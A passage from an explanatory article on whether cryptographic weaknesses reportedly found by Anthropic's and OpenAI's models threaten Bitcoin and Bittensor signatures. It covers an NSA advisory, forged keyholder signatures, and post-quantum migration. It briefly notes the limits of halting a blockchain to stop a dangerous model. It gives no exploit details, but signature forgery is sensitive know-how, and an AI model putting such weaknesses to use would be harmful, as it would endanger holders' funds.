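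Falling prices are also a crude way to stop a dangerous model. They hurt every subnet, including those doing harmless work such as protein folding, and they don't affect model weights that people have already saved.

### The cryptography warning

The December warning also raised the possibility that someone could forge the signatures that blockchains depend on. Each account has a private key, which its owner uses to sign transactions, and a public key, which others use to check the signatures. Anyone who could work out the private key from the public one could spend the owner's money.

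In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They didn't name the affected methods or explain how to exploit them. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the statement leaves open whether the problem extends to elliptic curves, the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures.

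The best public clue is the NSA's advice. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Valsorda (2026) notes that it tells organizations to look for most elliptic-curve methods but not for RSA, an older alternative, and infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. An attack might still be so expensive that few organizations could afford it, which would fit the official assurance that there is no immediate and widespread threat.

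If Valsorda is right, both Bitcoin and Bittensor could be at risk. Bitcoin's signatures use a 256-bit elliptic curve. Bittensor's standard wallets use a different signature method, sr25519, which is built on one of the curves Valsorda names. Neither the statement nor the advisory shows that anyone can forge either kind of signature today.

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had reassured its customers that Anthropic's research didn't affect Bitcoin's or Ethereum's signatures, but it was responding to earlier papers about lattices, a different area of mathematics. Anthropic says the new weaknesses are unrelated to those papers, so Coinbase's assurance doesn't settle whether the new weaknesses affect the signatures.

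Forged signatures could do more damage on Bittensor than theft. Someone who could forge the signatures of the Foundation's three keyholders might be able to replace the network's software, and someone who could forge validators' signatures could redirect miners' pay. In principle, a government that could forge signatures could halt the chain, but it couldn't delete a model's weights this way or stop miners from running the model on their own machines.

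Both blockchains could switch to post-quantum signatures, but users would have to move their tokens to new keys, and anyone who missed the change might remain exposed. The new signatures are also much larger (2,420 bytes for a common version, compared with 64 for the elliptic-curve kind), so each block would have room for fewer transactions.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027. Bitcoin may need longer because its users have to agree on a new version and install it. Bittensor's keyholders can change the rules for everyone, which could help it switch in time, but its founders have promised to give up that central control.
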